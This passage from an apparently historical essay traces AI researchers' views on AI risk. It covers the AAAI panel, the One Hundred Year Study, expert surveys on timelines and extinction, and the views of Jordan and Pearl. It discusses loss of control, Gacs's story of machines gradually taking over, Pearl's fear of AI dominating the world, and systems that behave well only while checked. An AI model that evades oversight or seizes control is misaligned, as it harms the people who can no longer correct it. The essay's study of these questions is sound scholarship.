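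Five years after the panel would be 2014, a year before Musk's grant, but the slides are undated, so the change may not have come before the money. The Future of Life Institute, which received the grant, hosts the slides. It's therefore unclear from the timing whether the money influenced the change, although the reason Selman gave was technical.

He proposed limiting what AI systems can do, by provably constraining their behaviour or by using separate programs to monitor them as they run. The panel had recommended research on verification for much the same purpose, but had not treated it as urgent.

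### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought one panel could not settle such questions, and in early 2014 he proposed a permanent programme to Stanford University. It became the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes experts every five years to assess the field and its effects on society. Four of the seven members of its first standing committee had served on the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Alan Mackworth.

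The founding memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), lists 18 topics, including privacy, the philosophy of mind, and loss of control. On loss of control, Horvitz asks whether such outcomes are possible, what paths might lead to them, and what research would help. He wants to address people's anxieties "even if they are unwarranted", either by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He thus reopened a question on which the panel had reached a conclusion, though he still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to matter more than the worries some people had voiced.

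A later account of the panel's findings also differed from the interim report. Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, told an AI conference that the findings included "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control, and a need to understand how to specify and control what systems do. She also listed technical surprises that might cause a jump in abilities, with deep learning as the example. The interim report doesn't mention deep learning, and it describes "overall skepticism" rather than "differences of opinion". Her version may be closer to the actual discussion, given McAllester's dissent, but disagreement was also much easier to acknowledge by 2015.

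### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

By October 2015 Dietterich was president of AAAI. He and Horvitz finally gave a technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), an article for computer scientists. They argued that such an explosion conflicts with what is known about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires, but acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally.

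They don't spell the argument out, but a simple example shows its force. If a reasoning problem with n uncertain quantities takes 2ⁿ steps, and today's machine can handle 40 quantities, then a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about 50, and one a thousand times faster again only about 60.

The weakness is that this applies to exact answers in the hardest cases, which an intelligent machine may not need. McAllester had worked on the trade-off between exactness and computation. In *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, McAllester and Singh (online 2013) consider an agent that has to plan without seeing the full state of its world. If the state consists of n yes-or-no facts, exact beliefs about it require 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while an agent that keeps only a separate probability for each fact needs n. Such an agent can act, even though it loses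 track of how the facts depend on each other and, in the standard version of the method, the error grows with the number of facts.

People are subject to the same limits of computation, yet some are much better scientists than others. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs machines better than people do. Pearl had defended probability in much the same way when critics called it impractical. Complexity may well limit how far an intelligence explosion could go, but that limit need not be anywhere near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allow that self-design might produce significant jumps in competence.

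They asked their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer classes of risk:

| Class of risk | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A home robot meets a situation that its designers did not foresee | Verify the software, and have a second process check its behaviour against the designers' intentions |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker alters the training data or the utilities | Make sure that systems can survive attacks before they control high-stakes decisions |
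| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 mph | Build systems that work out what people intend, and ask when unsure |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from the autopilot without understanding the situation | Predict when a person will need to take control, and brief them |
| Socioeconomic effects | Median wages fall behind output per person | Find policies that spread the gains |

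The third class is the alignment problem as it would arise in a car. Dietterich and Horvitz recognised this, writing that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same theme. Their remedy was a machine that reasons about what people mean, but this does not answer the objection Yudkowsky had made to Steinhardt two years earlier, that a machine might fully understand what people want and still pursue something else.

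They also called for deeper study of superintelligence and of even temporary losses of control, although they judged such risks to be "very small and far in the future". Dietterich had told reporters in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps "not the biggest of our worries", and he evidently still thought so. The estimated probability had barely changed, but the advice had shifted from reassuring people about a small risk to studying it. Multiplying the probability by the stakes would have justified that study all along.

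Evidence alone does not seem to have persuaded these researchers. Selman pointed to progress in perception, but Dietterich and Horvitz opened their article with warnings about AI that prominent figures had made over the previous year, and wrote that there had been "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. Public attention seems to have mattered to them at least as much as evidence.

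### Horvitz in 2024

The panel's call for research on verification has held up better than its reassurance, though AI systems turned out to be harder to verify than anyone at Asilomar had reason to expect. In 2009 Horvitz told New Scientist that researchers were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for them to understand. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that this had happened. He contrasted programs built on clear principles of probability and utility, such as Pathfinder, with large neural networks, whose detailed operation "remains a mystery". He called for urgent work to understand these networks and hoped that researchers would connect them to the older theory within a decade. His list of recognised risks includes biosecurity, privacy, and safety and reliability, but not loss of control.

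## What researchers said in interviews and surveys from 2011 on

The AAAI panel had reported a consensus without attributing views to named researchers. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a reader of the web forum LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, began emailing researchers and publishing their answers under their names. In his standard email, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), Kruel said that he was not a journalist and wanted to "estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". Respondents ranged from AGI researchers such as Shane Legg to the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

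### Kruel's dates

Kruel asked by what year each person would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, counts 37 interviewees, of whom 20 gave all three dates. Four of the interviewees worked on probability or on theories descended from Solomonoff's:

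| Interviewee | Main subject | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Korb | Bayesian AI | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |
| Michael Littman | Learning and decisions under uncertainty | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Laurent Orseau | AGI | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Eray Ozkural | Solomonoff's designs for AI | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Median of the 20 full answers | | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

Korb and Littman, who were closest to the UAI community, gave much later dates than the two who hoped to build general intelligence. Four people are too few to generalize from, but AGI researchers also appear to be more optimistic than other AI researchers in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a larger collection of public forecasts.

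Kruel had no sampling method. He said he wrote to everyone who was famous, listed on Wikipedia, or suggested by his readers, and to everyone he could find by searching for terms such as "AIXI" and "reinforcement learning". Of the 27 interviewees whom AI Impacts sorted by type, ten were AGI researchers, a far higher share than in any computer science department. The answers were also public, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* notes that voluntary public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys do.

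Counting only the complete answers biases the median further. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away may not see much point in picking three years for it. Kruel published ten of the interviews as one batch, and five of those ten people gave all three dates. Their even-odds years were 2020, 2026, 2030, 2032 and 2200, with a median of 2030. Four of the others declined the format but made their views clear. John Tromp didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime, which he took to mean another 40 years. Michael Dyer's answer implies a date of about 2100 or later, Donald Loveland's implies more than a century, and Leo Pape expected it to take at least several hundred years. Including these four moves the median from 2030 to some time after 2050. The fifth, Peter Gacs, is left out because his answer of at least 80 more years was for a probability of about 90%.

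So 2035 is probably too early as a summary of what the 37 believed.

### Their reasons

Korb, a Bayesian with no connection to the Singularity Institute, accepted much of its position, and his objection was almost entirely about timing. He thought that an intelligence explosion would follow if people reached general AI by understanding intelligence, but not necessarily if they did it by copying recordings of a brain. He called research on the risks "the key issue in the ethics of AI" and said that work on AGI might have to stop if there was no good case for going ahead, but he added that no project was close to success.

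He estimated a 10% chance by 2050, within the careers of students he was then teaching. But if the other 90% of the probability falls after 2050, much of it after 2200, he could reasonably think that later researchers would know far better what to work on.

Other interviewees doubted that a machine could improve itself quickly. Kruel asked how likely an AI with human-level skills was to become vastly superhuman within five years. In the same batch of ten, Monica Anderson, a programmer with her own AI company, answered 0.00%, while Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, answered "near certainty".

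Some of the doubters gave reasons. Tromp expected self-modification to need plenty of interaction with the real world, which a faster processor would not speed up. Orseau thought that if there were an easy way to improve the brain's software, natural selection would probably have found it. Orseau's argument is not very convincing, because brains had to run on little energy and fit inside a skull, limits that engineers don't face.

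Ozkural drew his argument from Solomonoff's own theory. In a search through possible programs, each extra bit in the length of the solution doubles the time needed to find it, so faster hardware helps only a little. Dietterich and Horvitz made a similar appeal to computational complexity four years later, with the same weakness. Ozkural didn't find the argument reassuring either. He thought that agents with selfish or expansionist goals would be very dangerous, and advised against building any fully autonomous agents.

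The third common reaction was irritation. Asked about extinction, Pat Hayes, a well-known researcher on knowledge representation, replied "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Littman put the probability at "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small positive number, and complained that every demonstration of his work drew a question about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. His view was much the same in 2015, when *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quoted him calling predictions of computers waking up and turning on people "simply not realistic".

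Gacs, who works on algorithmic information theory, the subject Solomonoff helped found, said that the question about rapid self-improvement "presupposes a particular sci-fi scenario that I do not believe in". That looks like the sort of objection to the genre that Gieryn's theory predicts. But Gacs also told a story of his own, which he had thought up almost forty years before. The Soviet Union and the United States go to war and consult their computers. Each computer advises its government to drop the first bomb on its own headquarters. The Americans have enough common sense to refuse, but the Soviets obey and win, because the advice was correct for both sides. From then on, machines rule. He meant the story as a fast version of a gradual process, in which people hand over decisions day by day because they benefit from it. He thought nobody could regulate that process the way governments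 regulate dangerous bacteria.

Gacs objected to the idea of a sudden takeover, but he had worried about a gradual one since the 1970s. Kruel's interviews only partly support Muehlhauser's finding that most researchers he approached had never studied the arguments. Gacs had only glanced at LessWrong and supposed that its questions came from Ray Kurzweil's books, which he hadn't read. Loveland, who had been retired for ten years, first heard of Hutter's work from Kruel's email. Neither had read the safety community's work, but Gacs had thought about its subject, and Korb's answers suggest that he had too.

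### A badly built question

The answers on extinction are harder to use than the dates. Kruel asked for

P(human extinction | badly done AI)

where "badly done" meant an AGI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". Korb pointed out that, with no time limit, the probability of human extinction is 1. (Kruel then added "within 100 years".) Korb also objected to "provably", since little outside mathematics is provable, and Pape said that nobody could prove any aspect of the operation of even the simplest machines.

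They were right that the condition is ambiguous, and this affects the numbers. Read literally, it covers practically every self-modifying AI that anyone might build, but in casual use "badly done" already suggests that something has gone wrong. Tim Finin and Brandon Rohrer may therefore have been answering different questions when they gave 0.001 and "<1%". Loveland said 95%, but he was thinking of artificial minds eventually replacing humans as a stage of evolution, and he felt that people were safe for this century. Pei Wang, the AGI researcher who had criticised Bayesian methods, saw little sense in giving a probability at all. AI Impacts concludes only that most interviewees seemed to find extinction implausible, and the answers don't support a more exact conclusion.

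### Polls of whole groups

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a question about dates to four groups. They had noticed that some people worried about superintelligent machines while others ignored the subject or called it science fiction, and they wanted to know how opinion was distributed. Their machine had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give a median of even odds around 2040 to 2050, and nine in ten by 2075. By group, the medians were:

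| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |

The most cited authors' date for a 50% chance of AGI was ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts' date, but their dates for 10% and 90% were only two and five years later. If those who answered were typical of their groups, a belief that AGI was far away can't be the main reason the leading researchers stayed out of the AGI conferences. They may have had low opinions of the methods presented there or of the people who attended. But people interested in AGI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

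Opinion had been very different at the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference, where Charniak and Solomonoff spoke. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a poll there in which 82% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years or never happen.

### Surveys of machine learning authors

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, rather than to a hand-picked list. They kept the replies confidential and didn't mention the topic in the invitation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 replies from 1,634 authors, or 21%. Respondents and non-respondents differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country.

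The surveyed authors gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by about 2061. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and they gave 122 years, or about 2138. A machine that is better at every task is also better at every occupation, so the second date can't sensibly be later than the first. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, although no individual contradicted himself, because different people answered the two questions.

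A subtler difference in wording also affected the predicted dates. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability gave waits about 29% shorter than those asked for the probability by a given year. Kruel had used the first wording. If the effect was as large in his interviews, the other wording would have raised the median wait from 24 years to about 34, moving the median date from 2035 to about 2045.

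The dates researchers forecast were not related to their citations or seniority, but they differed greatly by the region where the researchers had studied as undergraduates. Those from Asia forecast a wait of 30 years, and those from North America 74. It is hard to think of technical knowledge that would explain this difference.

The survey also gave figures for probabilities that the AAAI panel had only called low. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. The median probabilities for the long-run effect on humanity were 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give research on the risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

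The 5% given confidentially in the survey is much higher than public interview answers such as "epsilon" and "ludicrous" would suggest. Researchers might have been more worried than they liked to admit, as one would expect if professional norms had kept them quiet. But the difference could have more ordinary causes. Hawking's warnings, Musk's grant and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* all came between the interviews and the survey, and may have changed opinions. The survey also asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, and some may have been reluctant to give any outcome 0%.

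A later survey makes the last explanation less likely. In October 2023, 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals answered a new version, first reported by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. One question asked directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no boxes to fill. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% again, and a mean of 16.2%. Since half of them answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

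Experts did not agree. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Researchers' forecast dates changed much more than their fears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the 2023 survey with a similar one from 2022. The median date for human-level AI fell from 2060 to 2047 in one year, during which ChatGPT appeared. The odd gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations remained, at more than 69 years.

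By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This does not show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since someone can want a slowdown because of jobs or misuse. Still, the mood had changed since 2009, when the panel had wanted to calm the public.

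### How well experts knew the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly machine learning authors, and got 111 replies. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the machine learning ideas was the Markov random field, which is closely related to the Bayesian network but has undirected links.

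| Concept | All experts who had at most heard of it | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |

Academics in this sample were more likely to know something about the alignment problem than about Markov random fields, a standard tool of probabilistic reasoning. Most were still unfamiliar with the more specific safety ideas. The safety researchers knew less about Markov random fields than the others did, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

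Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field also tested whether reading about the risks changes minds by giving each person one of four passages at random, including one by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got beyond the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that researchers had stayed away only because nobody had shown them the arguments.

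The experts also did not divide neatly into the two camps in this debate. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Unless many people skipped one of the questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both.

### The forecasts and what happened

In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 specific milestones and judged the experts "just right" overall. AI had started writing high-school essays in 2022, four years before the date by which the experts had given it a 50% chance, but it still could not fold laundry.

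By the end of 2026 they looked too cautious about mathematics and programming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. By Good's measure, this result favours the optimists over the sceptics by 10 log(0.81 / 0.30), or about 4.3 decibans, without counting that the proof came fourteen years early.

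Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment processing site on its own by 2028. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described a far bigger job, in which the AI model Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in another programming language in 11 days.

Machine learning researchers' forecasts seem to have been least accurate about their own work. In 2016 they estimated that it would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, to reach a 50% chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

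Kruel's question also covered science and engineering, so nobody can yet judge all the answers. Loosemore, who gave a 90% chance by 2025, was too early. Dyer named as an obstacle that IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not read a child's story and explain what the characters wanted. He was right, but he expected to wait until about 2100 for a machine that could, and large language models could do this by the early 2020s. Tromp thought that mathematics and programming needed too much understanding of the real world for machines to master them in his lifetime. On those two subjects, the median of 2035 has turned out more accurate than the later dates it left out, so the bias in Kruel's sample improved his result.

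None of this tests the answers about extinction.

### Where the probabilists are in these numbers

None of these surveys reports the answers of UAI authors separately. Many people who worked on probabilistic reasoning also published at NIPS and ICML, so the 352 respondents presumably include some of them, but they also include people who never worked on Bayesian networks. Grace and colleagues say only that their highly cited respondents were mostly in machine learning, with some in statistics, theoretical computer science and neuroscience.

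A bigger problem is that the median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, and so had started around 2010, after the AAAI panel had met. The people who built Pathfinder, or who argued with the fuzzy logicians in 1985, would be a small minority of the sample even if they had all replied. The dates respondents predicted did not vary with seniority, which is some reason to think that the older generation's timelines were not unusual. But this is not evidence of whether they took the dangers seriously in 1995, when nobody was running surveys.

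## Michael Jordan and Judea Pearl on human-level AI

Michael Jordan and Judea Pearl did as much as anyone to develop graphical models. Both have explained their views on human-level AI, while the surveys mostly did not collect reasons. Jordan, at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks human-level AI is the wrong goal and that talk of superintelligence distracts people from more urgent problems. Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped found UAI, has long wanted to build machines that think like people. He doubts that current methods will produce such a machine, and he fears what would happen if other methods did.

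### Jordan in 2014 and 2018

In October 2014 Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, asked Jordan whether he would think more or less of someone who believed in the singularity. Jordan said that luckily he never met such people, because he lived in "an intellectual shell of engineers and mathematicians". He understood the singularity to be "not an academic discipline", but partly philosophy and partly literature, and he had never seen it produce ideas for algorithms. (The shell had a gap in it. Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, had written about the dangers of AI with Hawking that same year.)

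Grouping a subject with science fiction is close to what Gieryn called boundary work. The remark about algorithms is a better objection because anyone can check it. It was mostly fair in 2014 but is much weaker now, because safety researchers have since helped develop training on human feedback, a method AI companies use to make chatbots.

Jordan set out his priorities in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he wanted to tone down the hype and develop the field as a human-centred engineering discipline. The essay opens with an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots near the heart of the fetus and said that the risk of Down syndrome had risen to 1 in 20. A further test could confirm or rule out the condition, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found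 that the risk figure came from a ten-year-old British study, which had used a machine with a lower resolution than the hospital's. He concluded that the spots were probably noise. His daughter was born healthy, but he believed that other parents had taken the test because of the same misapplied figure and that some had lost babies.

Bayes' rule shows how a better machine can lead to worse advice. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk before the scan was 1 in 400, and that on the old machine spots were 20 times as likely with the syndrome as without it. Seeing spots then raises the risk to about 1 in 21. If the new machine shows spots in ten times as many healthy fetuses, spots are only twice as likely with the syndrome, and the risk is about 1 in 200. Each part of the system worked, but a number from the old machine was applied to the new one without a record of where it came from. It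 isn't obvious that a more human-like computer would have prevented this mistake.

### The argument, step by step

Jordan's case, from the 2014 interview to his latest statements, comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody understands human intelligence well enough to copy it, and nobody will for a long time.
2. A copy would not solve the problems of systems that serve millions of people at once.
3. Those systems already do harm, and engineers lack the principles to make them safe.
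4. Talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, draws attention away from them.

Therefore, researchers should work on the large systems and leave human-level AI and its dangers aside.

The first premise is still true of the brain. Jordan told Gomes that understanding its deep principles would take decades or even hundreds of years. But he also said that neural networks had improved by becoming less like brains, since the brain pretty clearly does not use their main training method. If that is right, engineers don't need to understand the brain to match it, and the premise gives little reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time.

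Progress came quickly on language, the problem Jordan most wanted to work on. He had said he would study it if he had a billion dollars, and his example of a hard question was "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" He would have started with a single domain, such as geography, and widened it slowly. Large language models, which were trained on nearly every domain at once, now answer such questions on almost any subject.

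Jordan also predicted a "big-data winter" within two to five years, but investment in methods that need large amounts of data grew enormously. He soon complained about how the interview had presented him. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a mailing-list message, quotes his response that he considered big data "a transformative topic". He was more accurate in predicting that people would gradually begin conversing with the machines around them, and that passing the Turing test would be a media event of no great importance.

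Jordan's best example for the second premise is an app that recommends routes to the airport. It helps when only a few people use it, but if everybody does, it sends them all down the same road. A cleverer app would not fix this, because it would still lack information about who is late for a flight and who has an hour to spare. Jordan would let drivers in a hurry pay for the faster road, so that the people who have this information act on it.

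Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, extends this to intelligence in general. He compares a large language model to a culture because its abilities come from the writing of a vast number of people. He thinks emerging AI systems are more like markets than like chatbots or secretaries.

Jordan is right that more data does not eliminate private information. But designing a market is an intellectual activity, so by Good's definition an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Something with a collective origin can also act as a unit. A company, for example, is made up of many people but can pursue a goal that none of its customers share.

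### Error bars and incentives

The third premise is the strongest, and Jordan has done technical work on it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is accurate overall. But Jordan and his colleagues found that for some unusual proteins with little earlier data, its predictions led to confidence intervals that were far too narrow and missed the true value.

Their remedy, prediction-powered inference, combines the model's predictions with a small number of real measurements. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of 200 million proteins have some property. With so many proteins, the usual margin of error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the answer looks certain. Biologists then measure 500 of them at random. The model had predicted the property in 42% of these, and the true figure is 30%. The corrected estimate is

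average prediction for all proteins − average excess in the measured sample = 40% − 12% = 28%

If the model was wrong about 80 of the 500, the margin of error is about 3.3 points. The 500 measurements alone would have given 30%, with a margin of 4.0 points. The model still reduces the margin of error, and the answer now includes its uncertainty.

Jordan takes a similar approach to incentives. Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million, a useless drug passes 5% of the time by luck, and approval is worth $1 billion. Testing a useless drug then has an expected profit of 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = $40 million, so companies will test many of them. If the regulator limits the return to 20 times the cost of the trial, or $200 million, the expected profit falls to 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0. A company with a good drug that passes 80% of the time can still expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = $150 million. Jordan reports a proof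 that contracts prevent this kind of gaming if and only if each dollar staked on a useless product returns at most a dollar on average.

These results also bear on advanced AI. An AI system may know more than its supervisor, as a drug company knows more than the regulator. But the regulator can assume that the company wants money, and nobody can make a comparable assumption about a trained network's goals. The correction for AlphaFold also depends on the measured proteins being typical of the rest. Yudkowsky questioned the same kind of assumption in 2013, when he argued that a far more capable machine is no longer a sample from the same distribution.

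Jordan doesn't think engineers must understand how a system works inside to use it safely. He would explain a refused loan by showing the applicant, say, 50 similar people and which of them got loans. This is sensible for loans, but it would help less with a system that behaves well only while someone is checking.

### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

Jordan complains that public discussion offers a choice of "hype or hysteria". In *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, a May 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he worried most about the effect on people in their twenties, who hear from famous researchers that AI will either destroy humanity or leave them nothing to do. He called AGI "a PR term" and said he worried more about labour and capital than about AI "deciding to take over".

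Jordan gives no evidence of how much talent or money the subject has diverted, and most of the money in AI goes into building AI systems. The two subjects also overlap more than they once did. In 2014 a researcher could study markets and recommendation systems without considering autonomous machines. By 2026 AI agents were doing large jobs with little supervision, and anyone designing a market that includes them needs to know how they will behave when nobody is monitoring them.

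Jordan sees a danger in the pursuit of human-level AI. *How AI Fails Us*, which he co-wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, calls the vision of autonomous machines that outperform people "both unproductive and dangerous", partly because it concentrates power in an engineering elite. But he does not think people should worry about the machines themselves escaping control. In the 2026 interview he dismissed stories of brain-like machines merging into something uncontrollable as science fiction, and added: "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it."

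That is an odd rule for a statistician. It makes sense if nothing anyone does now could change the outcome, but Jordan did not argue that. Without that premise, his argument supports working on large systems, which few safety researchers would oppose, but gives no reason to ignore the other problem.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's dispute with mainstream AI is about what a machine can learn from data. In The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, he says he was once sure that probability was enough to capture human reasoning, and that he was wrong. He had noticed that experts who drew Bayesian networks always pointed the arrows from cause to effect, and judged badly when asked to point them from effect to cause. Causal networks were also easier to repair. If a carmaker moves one part, the builder of a diagnostic program changes one piece of the network and keeps the rest.

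He came to sort questions into three levels. Charniak's network, with the dog in the yard, has an example of each:

| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The man sees the dog in the yard. Is the family out? | 0.34 |
| Intervention | The man puts the dog in the yard himself. Is the family out? | 0.15 |
| Counterfactual | The family is out and the dog, which is healthy, is in the yard. Would it have been there if they had stayed home? | 0.22 to 0.33 |

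Pearl writes the second quantity as P(F | do(D)), where "do" marks an action. Putting the dog out overrides its usual reasons for being outside, so its location is no longer evidence about the family, and the probability stays at 0.15.

Observations alone can't establish this. A record of thousands of evenings might list only whether the family was out and whether the dog was out. A second network could reverse the arrow, so that the dog's going out causes the family to leave. With P(D) = 0.396, P(F | D) = 0.34, and a matching value for evenings when the dog stays in, it fits the record exactly as well as the original. But in the reversed network, putting the dog out does raise the probability that the family leaves, to 0.34. Choosing between the two networks requires an experiment or an assumption.

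Even experiments don't settle the third question. They can show that a healthy dog goes out on 90% of evenings when the family is away and 30% when it is home. So on somewhere between 20% and 30% of evenings, the dog would go out whether or not the family was home. Dividing by 0.9 gives the range in the table, and only a model of why the dog goes out can narrow it.

In 2018 Pearl told Quanta Magazine, in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting", but he was surprised at how many problems curve fitting had solved. He thought the next step was a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and find new answers.

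### ChatGPT and the firing squad

Then ChatGPT began to answer questions on the third level. Pearl tried it on an example from his book, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked what would have happened if one of them had not fired. After some prompting, it gave what he called an A+ answer, that the other soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl said in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) that he had to reconsider his proof, because he had overlooked the possibility that the training text might itself contain causal information, written by people who already understood causes.

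The mathematics still holds, because it concerns observations of patients or dogs, not text such as a medical textbook. But the argument failed as a forecast of what deep learning could do. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that text is only one way around the barrier. A program that acts and observes the results has data from the second level. Pearl partly agreed, placing such programs at level "one and three-fourths", because they learn the effects of moves they have tried but can't work out the effects of untried ones without a causal model.

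He has also made his test harder. In the Peterman interview he wants an automated scientist that can work from raw data about patients, with no access to articles on the Internet, and he thinks language models would fail. They might, but no human scientist works without reading other people's research either. The 2018 standard was a machine that plans experiments and finds new answers, and the AI systems that were leading part of Anthropic's research by August 2026 had made a lot of progress toward it.

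### From raising children to a new species

Pearl had never doubted that machines could reach human level. In 2018 he told Quanta that robots would "absolutely" have free will, or at least the sensation of it. He said the first sign might be robot footballers telling each other "You should have passed me the ball". He also thought robots would be capable of evil, and that people would recognise it when a robot consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain norms of behaviour.

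This did not seem to alarm him. He told XL Weekly (2022) that people raise children in the hope of passing on their values, with some risk of producing another Putin, and that it "usually works fine". A year later he told Mackenzie that he used to feel safe about AI, but that the machines, unlike human teenagers, would be a hundred million times faster than their parents. However well people programmed a sense of responsibility into this "new species", it might decide to dominate the world, as *Homo sapiens* had replaced the Neanderthals. He did not know how to even begin talking about controlling it.

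In January 2026, Sam Harris asked Pearl whether he took Good's fears of an intelligence explosion seriously. Pearl said that he absolutely did, and that he saw no "computational impediments to that horrifying dream" (Harris, 2026, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*). In the same conversation, he said that more data and larger models would not lead to AGI.

These two opinions are compatible. One is about whether a particular method will produce AGI, and the other is about what AGI would do, whoever builds it and however they do it. A low probability that the method will work affects only when AGI might arrive, and Pearl has drawn that conclusion himself. He told Mackenzie that he was "torn" about ChatGPT because it was taking resources away from the correct way of doing AI, but might therefore be keeping people safe.

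This reassurance depends on Pearl's judgment of the method, which he has already had to revise once. His own research could also remove it. He told Peterman that he saw no impediment to reaching AGI by combining language models with causal reasoning, "with the danger that it presents to us". He continues his research because he wants to understand how people think. McAllester was in much the same position in 2009, when he was working towards a chain reaction that he considered dangerous.

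### The curious robot

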